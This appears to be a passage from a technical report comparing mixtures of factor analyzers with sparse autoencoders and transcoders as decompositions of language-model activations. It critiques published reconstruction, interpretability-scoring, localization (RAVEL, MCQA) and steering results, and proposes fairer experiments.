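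Oldfield and colleagues matched the total number of parameters, including those in the gate that chooses the experts, and trained every replacement on 480 million tokens of web text.

| Network | Parameters, transcoder and mixture (millions) | Transcoder hidden units | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37.7 | 24,576 | 21,490 |
| Pythia-410M | 67.1 | 32,768 | 28,658 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 268 | 65,536 | 57,330 |
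| Llama-3.2-3B | 604 | 98,304 | 86,015 |

They also compared it with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output and have slightly more parameters. The mixture gave a lower next-token loss than both baselines at every K in all four networks. The paper plots these losses without listing their values. At the smallest K, the mixture's normalized squared error was up to ten times lower than the transcoder's. In another test, the networks continued 512 short prompts for 32 tokens, and those with the mixture matched the original continuations far more often.

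In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic arrived at a similar design, which they described in a preliminary update, *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Each transform has its own matrix of limited rank. In their best configuration, for every transform of rank 512 there are two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank takes the same share of the parameters. They trained the mixtures and transcoders of matching size on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

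Lindsey and colleagues found that, at a given L0, even their smallest mixtures had lower squared error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many steps, under their scaling rule). They caution that poor tuning might explain why the large transcoders stopped improving. They don't report next-token loss, but they do compare how the original layer and its replacement respond to tiny changes in the input. On a smaller 18-layer model, the mixtures matched the original layer's responses much better than the transcoders did.

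In both studies, L0 or K counts each expert as one unit, even though an active transform of rank 512 can move the output in 512 directions and a transcoder's hidden unit can move it in only one. The results therefore show that mixtures of linear maps imitate an MLP layer accurately with few active units, but not that the mixtures are simpler to describe.

Both designs receive the layer's full input, which the chosen experts transform, but an MFA has to compress the activation itself into a component label and R coordinates, and everything else is lost. Under the earlier sender-and-receiver scheme, a Mixture of Decoders would have to send the vector Dᵀz, which in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, as many as the output itself. The low loss of a Mixture of Decoders therefore doesn't suggest that an MFA with ten coordinates would do well.

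Oldfield and colleagues found that loss rose notably as they lowered the rank of the experts while keeping the parameter count equal. Lindsey and colleagues found that a range of ranks worked better than a single rank. These findings may also apply to MFAs, which is a reason to vary R between models and between the components of one model instead of fixing it at 10.

### Using task performance to set the allowed error

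Description length is measured at a chosen distortion δ, and the ranking of methods can change with δ. Fel and colleagues chose δ by measuring how much error tasks could tolerate. They rounded DINOv3's activations to coarser and coarser values, passed them to linear probes trained beforehand, and recorded the accuracy at each level of R². Classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected down to an R² of about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These limits correspond to the 20% and 10% distortion levels in their description-length study.

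The limits come from rounding errors, which are spread over many dimensions, whereas a dictionary or a mixture may lose one feature completely. If a reconstruction keeps 95% of the variance but drops everything related to depth, it passes the 0.9 limit, yet depth estimates made from it will be useless. It is safer to run the task on each method's own reconstructions.

For a language model, the task could be next-token prediction. A researcher could allow the loss to increase by, say, 0.05 nats and find the shortest description from each method that stays within that limit. This would compare the methods without assuming how squared error relates to usefulness.

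### The missing experiment

The reconstruction study of MFAs measured squared error, and nobody seems to have published the next-token loss of a language model running on MFA reconstructions. The most useful experiment would plot loss against the total number of bits, with both methods trained on the same activations. It would need these steps:

1. Choose one network and layer, and train MFAs and SAEs on the same tokens with the same preprocessing, including the same treatment of the markers that begin and end a text.
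2. Vary the number of components and the rank of the MFAs, and the width and L0 of the SAEs. Include a block-sparse dictionary and a set of token centres.
3. Encode each held-out activation with hard assignment for the MFA, round the coefficients, and count the bits for the label or support, the coefficients and a share of the decoder.
4. Substitute the reconstruction from the rounded code, without correcting its residual, and record the increase in loss and the KL divergence.
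5. Repeat step 4 on tasks that depend on context, such as identifying the indirect object.

Leaving out the residual correction matters because a correction would restore most of the activation for every method and hide the differences between them.

In the earlier bit count for Gemma layer 6, the MFA's message without corrections takes 225 bits, enough for only 9 active directions in the SAE. The SAE with an L0 of 50 takes 1,010 bits, and with that many the mixture could raise its rank from 10 to 49. A fair comparison would therefore pair a small mixture with a very sparse SAE, or an ordinary SAE with a mixture of much higher rank. Researchers have not reported the loss for either pair.

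The missing experiment could adapt the design of *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). That paper compares dictionaries of grouped directions with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2, using 24,576 directions and 300 million training tokens for each, at L0 values of 60, 120 and 240. It scores both next-token loss and KL divergence relative to zero ablation. Each group has six directions, so an L0 of 60 means 10 active groups out of 4,096. Specifying which groups are active takes 98 bits, compared with 603 bits for 60 separate directions. The new experiment would match the number of bits instead of L0 and add MFAs trained on the same tokens.

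## Scoring how understandable the parts are

The substitution test treats a dictionary and a mixture alike because it needs only a reconstructed vector. Scoring how well a person could understand a decomposition is harder, because the score depends on what counts as one part. In an SAE the natural part is a latent, meaning one direction together with its strength. In an MFA it could be a whole component, a centre, a position within a subspace or a single loading. Most published measures assume a latent. (The worked examples in this section are this report's own arithmetic.)

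Reconstruction quality can't replace these measures. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that a better trade-off between error and sparsity didn't reliably lead to better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries, did slightly worse on reconstruction but much better at separating concepts.

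### Eight measures applied to a mixture

SAEBench contains eight measures, all designed for latents. The last two columns below show how using MFA components as the parts affects each measure.

| Measure | What it tests in an SAE | Carries over to an MFA? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network predicts from reconstructions | Yes | None |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts where it is active | Yes, for membership of a component | A separate test for the position inside the component |
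| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept | Partly | Count a component's coordinates as separate inputs |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent fails where a more specific one is active | No | Score a set of components together |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping some latents changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone | Partly | Swap whole components or subspaces, not single loadings |
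| Unlearning | Whether forcing some latents to negative values removes knowledge of one subject | No | A new intervention, since a responsibility can't be negative |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether setting some latents to zero removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | No | A rule for what replaces a deleted component |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether setting one class's latents to zero harms only that class's classifier | No | The same rule |

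The last two rows fail because deleting a part has a different effect in a mixture than in an SAE. Suppose a classifier should identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. In an SAE, setting the gender latents to zero removes a few terms from a sum and leaves the rest. In an MFA with hard assignment, setting the chosen responsibility to zero removes the entire reconstruction, including the information about profession. A researcher could substitute the next most likely component or the average activation, but the score would then partly measure the choice of substitute.

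Some of the measures are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports five runs of each SAEBench evaluation, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE. The standard deviation was at most 0.3% of the mean for RAVEL and for sparse probing with five latents, 3 to 6% for spurious correlation removal, and 16 to 39% for targeted probe perturbation when only a few latents were set to zero. A single run of targeted probe perturbation therefore couldn't rank an MFA against an SAE, even with a good rule for deleting components.

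Automated interpretability does well in this test, since a difference of 0.04 between two single runs is large enough to trust. But varying the seed doesn't show how much scores depend on the way researchers set up the scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to choices in the pipeline. For example, showing the language model more examples of a feature tends to raise scores slightly, perhaps only because the descriptions become more general. Researchers comparing an MFA with an SAE therefore need to use the same pipeline for both, including the same number and length of examples.

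### Predicting where a part is active

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes automated interpretability in three stages. First, a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description. A scorer then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the last stage averages the results over features. In OpenAI's simulation scoring (2023), the scorer predicts how active the feature is, while in EleutherAI's detection scoring (2024) it only decides whether a passage activates the feature. EleutherAI's system, which also uses open models, costs about 150 times less.

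Scoring requires only one number for each part on each token: a latent's strength, the norm of a block's coordinates, or an MFA component's responsibility. Detection is better than simulation for comparing these parts. Responsibilities are often close to 0 or 1, so simulating a component mostly means predicting membership, whereas simulating a latent also means predicting its strength.

The score depends heavily on which inactive passages the scorer is given. Karvonen and colleagues mix passages that activate a latent to different degrees with random ones. Random passages make an easy test for a component about films, because few of them mention films. Passages from neighbouring components would make a harder test. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 components with their three nearest neighbours, and found that 61% had the same theme as at least one neighbour and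 20% had the same theme as all three. If a component and its neighbours are all about films, the description "films" wouldn't distinguish between them. The equivalent test for an SAE would use passages where the chosen latent is inactive but latents with similar directions are active.

Some versions of the test have no inactive passages. Xu and colleagues describe a judge that reads a held-out passage activating the feature and decides whether it fits the feature's core meaning. If every test passage activates the feature, a judge that always answers yes gets a perfect score, and vague descriptions score well.

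A scorer can also succeed without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing, a variant of detection in which the scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and has to judge whether the marks are in the right places. In the stored tests for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, each active example is a 17-token window centred on the feature's peak. Answering yes whenever the ninth token was marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.979 over 500 features, against 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. If a comparison centred the SAE's passages this way but not the MFA's, the SAE would have an advantage unrelated to its features.

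Shuffling the descriptions between features is a simple way to check whether the score depends on the description. In a simulation test on 49 features, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

Even a description that predicts well may not reflect anything the decomposition discovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found patterns in 80% of sets containing the sentences that most activated a coordinate, 82% of sets containing those that most activated a random direction, and only 14% of sets containing randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly attribute this to local coherence, the tendency of nearby embeddings to come from similar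 sentences.

Local coherence is a particular problem for an MFA because its parts are neighbourhoods, and even a random activation and its nearest neighbours would probably look coherent. A suitable control would group random activations with their nearest neighbours, making each group as large as a typical component. For an SAE, the control would be random directions, with thresholds set so that they are active as often as the SAE's latents. Each method's score should be compared with its own control, since random neighbourhoods may be much easier to describe than random directions.

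### Positions within a subspace

Membership leaves out the ten coordinates that give an activation's position within a component. Scoring each loading like a latent doesn't work well, because the loadings can rotate freely. Shafran and colleagues' human annotators also disagreed about what the loadings capture. When they labelled a sample of 58 loadings as semantic or syntactic, their average Cohen's κ was only 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed perfectly when they labelled 29 whole components as broad or narrow (κ = 1).

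A better test would use only distances, which don't change under rotation. The judge reads a passage from a component and a description of how passages vary within that component, then decides which of two other passages from the same component is closer to the first in the ten coordinates. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The same test works for an SAE if closeness means having similar strengths on the same latents, and for a block-sparse dictionary if it means having similar coordinates in one block.

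Another option is to fix the axes before labelling them. Fel and colleagues do this with principal component analysis. In an MFA, the matrix WₖWₖᵀ doesn't depend on the rotation, so its eigenvectors give well-defined axes unless two eigenvalues are equal. This makes the labels reproducible, but they can still be unhelpful if a concept is curved. For example, if the weekdays lie on a circle, neither axis of the circle corresponds to a day.

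Mudide and colleagues' test for duplicate directions, a cosine similarity above 0.9, runs into the same problem. Suppose two MFA components vary in exactly the same plane, but the loadings of one lie at 45 degrees to those of the other. No pair of loadings has a similarity above 0.71, so the test misses the duplication. If U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the overlap

‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / R

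(with the squared norm summing the squares of all the entries) is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever the axes.

Fel and colleagues adapt cosine similarity in a related way, measuring the cosine between a linear classifier's direction for a concept and that direction's projection onto a block. Larger blocks score higher by chance. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.04 with a single direction, 0.07 with a block of four and 0.11 with a subspace of ten. Searching thousands of blocks for the best match raises all three values, so Fel and colleagues rightly include a baseline from random directions.

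### Counting active, dead and split parts

For one activation, an SAE with an L0 of 50 has 50 active parts and 50 coefficients. An MFA with hard assignment has one active component and ten coordinates, and it uses eleven dictionary columns. Any of these three numbers could serve as its L0. The number of components is suitable for measuring how many names a reader must look up, while the number of coordinates is suitable for comparing capacity.

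A dead latent is one that is never or almost never active. With soft assignment, no component of a mixture is completely dead, so the definition has to use hard assignment or the average responsibility. The threshold also needs to be lower. If 50 of an SAE's 65,536 latents are active at a time, the average latent is active 763 times per million tokens. In a mixture with 32,000 components, the average component is chosen only 31 times per million tokens, so most of a perfectly balanced mixture would count as dead at a threshold of 50 per million.

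Splitting and absorption describe how general concepts break up into specific ones. In an SAE, a latent for mammals may stop being active on pigs because a separate latent for pigs already implies the broader concept. Karvonen and colleagues test for absorption using first letters. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may fail to activate on a few such words for no obvious reason. This test would find absorption almost everywhere if applied literally to an MFA, because only one component describes each activation. A component for the word "snake" would always displace any component for words that begin with S.

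This also affects sparse probing and any other search for one part that matches a concept. Suppose a concept's examples are split equally among 20 components that contain nothing else. Together the components identify the concept perfectly, but each one finds only 5% of the examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true examples it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, is 0.095. A fairer test would choose a set of neighbouring components using their centres alone, then measure how much of the concept the set covers. The number of components in the set would show how finely the mixture splits the concept.

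### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues compared the understandability of the two methods directly. For each method they took 50 activations from The Pile and wrote every reconstruction as a sum of vectors vᵢ. An MFA has two such vectors, the centre μₖ and the local offset Wₖẑₖ. An SAE has one for every active latent, the direction multiplied by its strength. They labelled each vector as interpretable or not and computed

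IF(x) = Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over the interpretable parts / Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over all parts

The average interpretability fraction was 0.96 ± 0.2 for MFAs and 0.29 ± 0.2 for SAEs. With 50 activations, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from differences in how the researchers judged the parts.

For a centre, they used a description written from passages with high likelihood under the component. For a local offset, graduate students compared the activation with its ten nearest and ten farthest neighbours within the component. The offset passed if the activation and its nearest ten shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the farthest ten. For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether its Neuronpedia description was relevant to the token in context.

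The last test is stricter in several ways. A coherent latent still fails if its description is poor, whereas an offset has no written description. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and may not fit when it is only weakly active. A latent that tracks punctuation or helps to predict the next word may also seem irrelevant to the meaning of the current token. The farthest neighbours are an easier contrast for the offset than random members would be, because they are the members of the component least like the activation.

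Mistakes by the language model don't explain the gap by themselves. On a sample of 100 labels, its agreement with human annotators had a κ of 0.61. Even if every disagreement were a latent that the model had wrongly rejected, the share of interpretable latents would rise from 0.29 to only about 0.48. But the annotators and the model answered the same question about the same descriptions, so their agreement doesn't show how latents would do on the test for offsets.

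### Weighting by length

The score also depends on the number of parts. An MFA needs two positive judgements for a perfect score, while an SAE may need dozens. The formula adds the lengths of the vectors, which gives many small parts a large combined weight. Suppose an SAE has one interpretable latent that contributes a vector of length 10 and 49 uninterpretable ones that each contribute a vector of length 1, all perpendicular. The interpretability fraction is 10/59, or 0.17, although the interpretable latent accounts for 67% of the reconstruction's squared length.

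In an MFA, the weighting favours the centre, which includes the average of all activations. Suppose this global mean has length 8, a centre differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 4, and the local offset also has length 4. If only the centre is interpretable, the fraction is 0.69. Subtracting the global mean lowers it to 0.5. An SAE stores much of the same mean in its learned offset c, which the formula leaves out, so the mean counts towards the MFA's score but not the SAE's.

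The published figures suggest that weighting wasn't the main cause of the gap, however. Shafran and colleagues also report that 75% of the active latents weren't directly interpretable. If that is an unweighted count, 25% were interpretable, which is close to the 29% after weighting by length. For the MFA, a standard deviation of 0.2 is about the largest possible with a mean of 0.96, and would arise if 48 of the 50 activations scored 1 and two scored 0. So either nearly all the offsets passed, or they were so short that failing made no difference to the score. Separate pass rates for centres and offsets would show which.

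The fraction also doesn't count whatever the reconstruction leaves out. We can roughly correct for this by multiplying it by the share of variance explained, which Bhalla and colleagues put at about 0.55 for an MFA and 0.85 for a typical SAE. The products are 0.53 and 0.25, so the MFA would still score higher, but by a factor of about two instead of three. These figures come from different models and layers, and the calculation mixes lengths with variances, so it shows only the likely size of the effect.

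A repeat of the study could remove most of these differences:

- Subtract the same global mean from the activations before either method decomposes them.
- Write descriptions for centres, local positions and latents with the same language model, from the same number of passages.
- Judge every part by the same prediction task, with shuffled descriptions as a control.
- Weight each part by vᵢ · x̂ / ‖x̂‖², its share of the reconstruction. These shares add up to 1, though some can be negative.
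- Use several SAEs at each layer. Karvonen and colleagues recommend L0 values between 20 and 200, because many measures vary with sparsity.

The fourth change makes sense only together with the first. In the example with a global mean of length 8, weighting by share without subtracting the mean would give the centre 83% of the total.

### Detecting a class with one block

Fel and colleagues tested understandability without written descriptions. For each of the 1,000 classes in the image collection ImageNet-1k, they looked for the single part of a dictionary that best detects it. An SAE latent gives each patch of an image one number, and the image's score is the largest of these numbers over its 196 patches. An image counts as a member of the class if its score passes a threshold.

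A block gives each patch b numbers, which Fel and colleagues had to reduce to one for the test. For every pair of a class and a block, they used logistic regression to fit a direction inside the block that distinguishes patches in images of that class from other patches. The patch's number is its coordinate along that direction. They then chose the threshold and the block with the highest F1. Blocks did better than the SAE at every level of sparsity, and the gap widened as b grew. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that blocks carry finer, more class-selective concepts.

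The fitted direction may explain part of the gap. In a four-dimensional block, the regression uses the class labels to set a direction's three free parameters, whereas for an SAE latent it can choose only the sign. One block can also serve as the "single concept" for many classes, with a different direction for each. If a block contains a circle of dog breeds, the regression can fit a direction that points at any breed, while an SAE needs a latent that already points there.

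A calculation shows how much fitting a direction can help. Suppose that within a four-dimensional block, patches of one class differ from the others by two standard deviations in some direction. The fitted direction ranks a random patch from the class above a random patch from outside it 92% of the time. A fixed axis captures a quarter of the squared separation on average, which corresponds to a separation of one standard deviation, and ranks the pair correctly 76% of the time. The SAE can partly compensate by choosing among thousands of latents. The benefit of fitting grows with b, so the widening gap could reflect either fitting or better concepts.

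Fel and colleagues also measured how smoothly each part's activity varies across an image, without using class labels. They measured a block's activity by its norm and a latent's by its absolute strength. With 64 active parts, the maps were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single directions. This supports the idea that blocks keep together concepts that an SAE splits among several latents. But a block of four has four times as many coordinates as a latent, so 64 active blocks should also be compared with 256 active latents, or 16 blocks with 64 latents.

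### Equal fitting, equal reading

One way to make the class-detection test fairer is to score the blocks without a fitted direction, using either their norm or a principal axis chosen without class labels. This may be too harsh on the blocks, since the norm doesn't distinguish one breed on the circle from another.

The other way is to let the SAE use b latents and fit a regression on them, which is sparse probing with k = b and gives the same number of fitted weights. But choosing any four of 32,768 latents takes 55 bits, against 13 bits for choosing one of 8,192 blocks, so the SAE would have far more freedom in selection. To limit this, the researcher could group each latent beforehand with the three latents that most tend to be active with it. If blocks still did better, their advantage would have to come from the directions they learned. The researcher could also run this test on an MFA,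 using its component's coordinates as inputs, with ten fitted weights instead of four.

Measures based on descriptions need to limit how much is read, rather than how much is fitted. For one activation, a reader needs two descriptions with an MFA, one of the component and one of the position inside it, but 50 with an SAE that has an L0 of 50. Keeping only the SAE's two largest latents would equalize the number of descriptions.

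However, two descriptions can differ greatly in length. Describing both ends of a component's ten axes might take 20 short labels, plus one for the component itself. A mixture with 8,000 components would then need 168,000 labels, more than twice the 65,536 for a Gemma Scope SAE. The mixture would still need fewer labels to describe a single activation, at 21 against 50 for the SAE.

A word limit would cover both cases. The judge would read up to, say, 100 words about the parts of one activation, largest first, and pick which of ten passages the activation came from. The wrong passages would include some from nearby activations, chosen by distance in the original space so that neither method affects how hard the test is. Plotting accuracy against the word limit would show whether an MFA's two parts help the judge more than an SAE's first few latents, and whether the SAE catches up when the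 limit is high enough to describe all fifty.

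## Causal tests of localization and steering

An intervention test changes one part of an activation while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This suits both methods, because the prediction is about the network's behaviour and it doesn't matter whether the part is a direction, a centre or a whole subspace. Localization tests ask whether a method has parts that carry one particular variable, such as the continent a city is in. Steering tests ask whether pushing activations along a direction, or towards a centre, makes the network write about the matching concept. (Standard errors, estimated baselines and worked examples in this section are this report's own arithmetic.)

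### Swapping one variable between two prompts

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark whose localization tests swap information between two prompts.

1. The network runs on a base prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, and the method encodes both activations at one layer and token.
2. The chosen parts of the base code take the values they have in the counterfactual code.
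3. The method decodes the mixed code, and the network continues from there. For SAEs, the new activation also keeps the residual of the base activation, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays as it was.
4. The output counts as correct if it matches the prediction of a simple causal model of the task.

Swapping avoids the problem that deletion causes for a mixture, because the counterfactual prompt supplies something to put in place of the removed component.

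MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt. The variable is the position of the correct choice. Suppose the correct choice is fourth in the base prompt and second in the counterfactual, and the two prompts label their choices with different letters. If the swap transfers only the position, the network should give the letter of the second choice in the base prompt. If the network gives the letter of the correct choice in the counterfactual, the swap has transferred the answer as well.

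RAVEL tests whether a method can separate the continent, country and language of a city. Swapping Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris should change the answer from Europe to Asia, but the answer to a question about language should still be French. Half of the base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. The original benchmark, *RAVEL* (2024), compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B, but the scores below come from the version in MIB.

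### Learned masks

Someone has to decide which parts to swap. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns this from the training prompts. It gives each part a number m between 0 and 1 and forms the mixed code

(1 − m) × base value + m × counterfactual value

Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the network's output matches the prediction, while a schedule pushes every mask value m towards 0 or 1. The parts can be SAE directions, principal components (PCA) or the coordinates of the raw activation. In published tables, "DBM" alone means the version that uses raw activation coordinates.

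Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a new subspace directly from the causal model's predictions instead of choosing among existing parts, so Mueller and colleagues use it as an upper reference for methods that learn their parts without labels. They give it 16 dimensions for the position in MCQA and an eighth of the activation's dimensions for RAVEL (288 on Gemma-2-2B).

For the MFA, Shafran and colleagues first pick the most likely component for an activation. The mask then covers the component's identity and its local coordinates. This treats each loading as a separate part, although the loadings can rotate freely within their subspace. A different rotation would change which parts the mask can select, so the score may depend partly on where training started.

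### The localization scores

The table gives the percentage of correct outputs at each method's best layer. Shafran and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from the benchmark, although some differ by up to three points from those in Mueller and colleagues' table. The last column comes from that table and shows the result of swapping the whole activation without decomposing it. The MFA scores are for the validation split, which may not be the split used for the other columns.

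| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 62 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 56 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 57 |
| | MCQA position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 62 |
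| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 57 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 53 |
| | MCQA position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 68 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. It also beats DBM on five and slightly exceeds DAS on continents in both models.

The MFA's lead over the SAE on MCQA overstates how much its decomposition helps. Swapping the whole activation, with no decomposition, scores 77 on Gemma and 68 on Llama. The MFA scores only about three points higher, and the SAE scores lower. The SAE's result fits Mueller and colleagues' general finding that SAE features are no better for localization than raw coordinates.

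The MCQA dataset is also small, with 110 training prompts and 50 validation prompts (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Each score averages three kinds of counterfactual. A score of 80 has a standard error of about 6 points if all three succeed or fail together for a given prompt, and about 3 points if they are independent. The 15-point gap between the MFA and the SAE on Gemma is therefore probably real, but the two-point gap between the MFA and DBM could easily be due to chance.

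A mask that selects nothing can score above 50 on RAVEL. It leaves every output unchanged, which is correct for the half of the prompts that ask about another attribute and for any two cities that share the swapped one. Shafran and colleagues' scores for each layer give a rough idea of this baseline. In the last layers of Llama, the SAE settles at about 63 for continents, 56 for languages and 51 for countries, as it would if its mask had found nothing useful. Its best score for languages is 56.8, only about a point higher than in those layers.

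### What the mixture contributes

Shafran and colleagues ran two controls. The first replaces the mixture with a single factor analyzer of the same rank. The second keeps the mixture but lets the mask select only centres, not loadings. They ran the second control on Gemma only.

| Variable | MFA | Single factor analyzer | Centres only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Gemma (continent, language, country) | 85.7, 64.0, 60.0 | same as the MFA | 86, 64, 59 |
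| MCQA position, Gemma | 80.2 | 35.0 | 39 |
| MCQA position, Llama | 70.5 | 34.8 | – |

On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer, which has no regions to choose between, does as well as the MFA. The MFA's lead over the SAE, as large as 14 points, therefore can't be evidence for dividing activations into regions. Shafran and colleagues read the centres-only result as a sign that regions capture these attributes, which is still plausible, since cities on the same continent may well cluster together.

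On MCQA, both controls fail almost completely. One of the three counterfactual types changes only the letters, so the position stays the same and the correct output is the original one. A mask that selects nothing therefore scores about 33, and the single factor analyzer scores barely above that.

The PCA results cast doubt on Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that harder variables need locality. Like the single factor analyzer, PCA uses one set of directions for all activations, but it gives the mask many more to choose from. It scores 77.9 on Gemma and 74.3 on Llama, slightly below the MFA in one model and slightly above it in the other. DAS reaches 92 with 16 global directions, so a small global subspace carries the position. The single factor analyzer probably fails because its 25 or 50 loadings follow the directions of greatest variance, which needn't be the ones that matter for this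 task.

The control matches the number of coordinates used for each activation, but not the number of vectors available. An MFA with 250 components of rank 50 has 12,750 vectors (250 centres and 12,500 loadings), while the single factor analyzer has only 50 loadings. A fairer control would give a global method as many vectors as the mixture has.

### Training on the task's own data

For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs for every layer on the benchmark's training prompts instead of using the large ones from the reconstruction study. The new MFAs had 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. They tried each number of components at two ranks and reported the best of the four combinations. The SAEs were trained on general text, and Mueller and colleagues say they didn't search exhaustively for good settings for any baseline.

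This difference could strongly favour the MFA. An MFA trained only on prompts about cities can use all its components for cities, whereas a general SAE has to cover every topic in the network's input. Selection with the mask is also easier for the smaller model, because for RAVEL the mask selects from at most 1,050 centres and loadings, compared with tens of thousands of SAE directions.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested SAEs on GPT-2 small, using the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Some SAEs were trained on sentences from the task and others on general web text. The paper compared both kinds with a dictionary built from labels, in which the vector for an attribute such as "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that attribute, minus the overall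 average. Both kinds of SAE had interpretable features for the task, and some of the task-trained designs could also edit attributes about as effectively as the labelled dictionary. An SAE trained on RAVEL's prompts might therefore close much of the gap to the MFA.

Too little task data can also cause problems. An MFA trained only on the tokens that the benchmark targets would have at most 880 activations to learn from (110 MCQA prompts, each with three counterfactuals, at two token positions). That is about nine per component with 100 components, or three to four with 250. These are too few to determine 25 or 50 loadings, so some components might be little more than stored examples. Shafran and colleagues don't say whether they also trained on the other tokens in the prompts.

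Choosing the best of four settings on the same validation prompts used for the final score adds a further bias. If the settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 6 points, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average. Real settings are tested on the same prompts and tend to succeed on the same ones, so the bias is probably smaller.

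The RAVEL scores at individual layers are harder to explain. In each of the last nine layers of Llama, the MFA scores 82 for continents, 67 for languages and 63 for countries, while the SAE has fallen to its baseline. In the final layers, the last token's activation should mostly encode the answer to its own prompt's question, and the city's activation has few attention layers left through which to affect the output. It isn't obvious how any method could swap an attribute there that the counterfactual prompt never asked about. The MFA's evaluation may have differed from the benchmark's, for example in how often the two cities shared an attribute. Running an empty mask through both evaluations would test this.

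DAS may not be the upper limit either. Arad and colleagues report that one team improved significantly on the benchmark's localization baselines by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. An activation may therefore contain a variable that no mask over linear parts can isolate.

### How the steering test works

For steering, Shafran and colleagues used the large MFAs trained on general text, so the training data are much more comparable here. They adapted the protocol of AxBench, a steering benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). At each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled 250 MFA centres and 250 SAE features and tested each one.

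1. The network continues the prompt "I think that" for up to 50 tokens while the intervention changes its activations.
2. The researchers repeat this at 15 strengths (the appendix lists 14), with eight completions at each.
3. GPT-4o-mini rates each completion from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the description of the concept, and from 0 to 2 for fluency.
4. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings, and the best strength gives the final score.

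Some SAE features suppress their concept, so the researchers also tried each feature with its sign reversed and kept the better result. This gave each SAE feature twice as many attempts as a centre.

They also tested three methods that start from a named concept. Prompting tells the network which concept to discuss. DiffMeans subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral texts from the average on 72 texts about the concept, then adds the difference as a steering direction. ReFT-r1 trains a direction for each concept.

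### Steering results

MFA centres beat SAE features and DiffMeans in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. ReFT-r1 and prompting beat all the unsupervised methods. Using more components gave no consistent improvement, unlike in the reconstruction study.

The advantage comes from the concept ratings. On Gemma, these were as high for MFA centres as for prompting and ReFT-r1. Fluency was lower.

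| Average fluency | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.967 | 1.004 | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| MFA-1K | 0.869 | 0.897 | 0.935 | 0.954 |
| MFA-8K | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| MFA-32K | 0.841 | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.927 | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.863 |
| Prompting | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Shafran and colleagues describe the MFA's fluency as slightly lower on average. That is fair for Llama, but on Gemma the MFA's fluency is 10 to 16% below the SAE's, and with 250 units per method, that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

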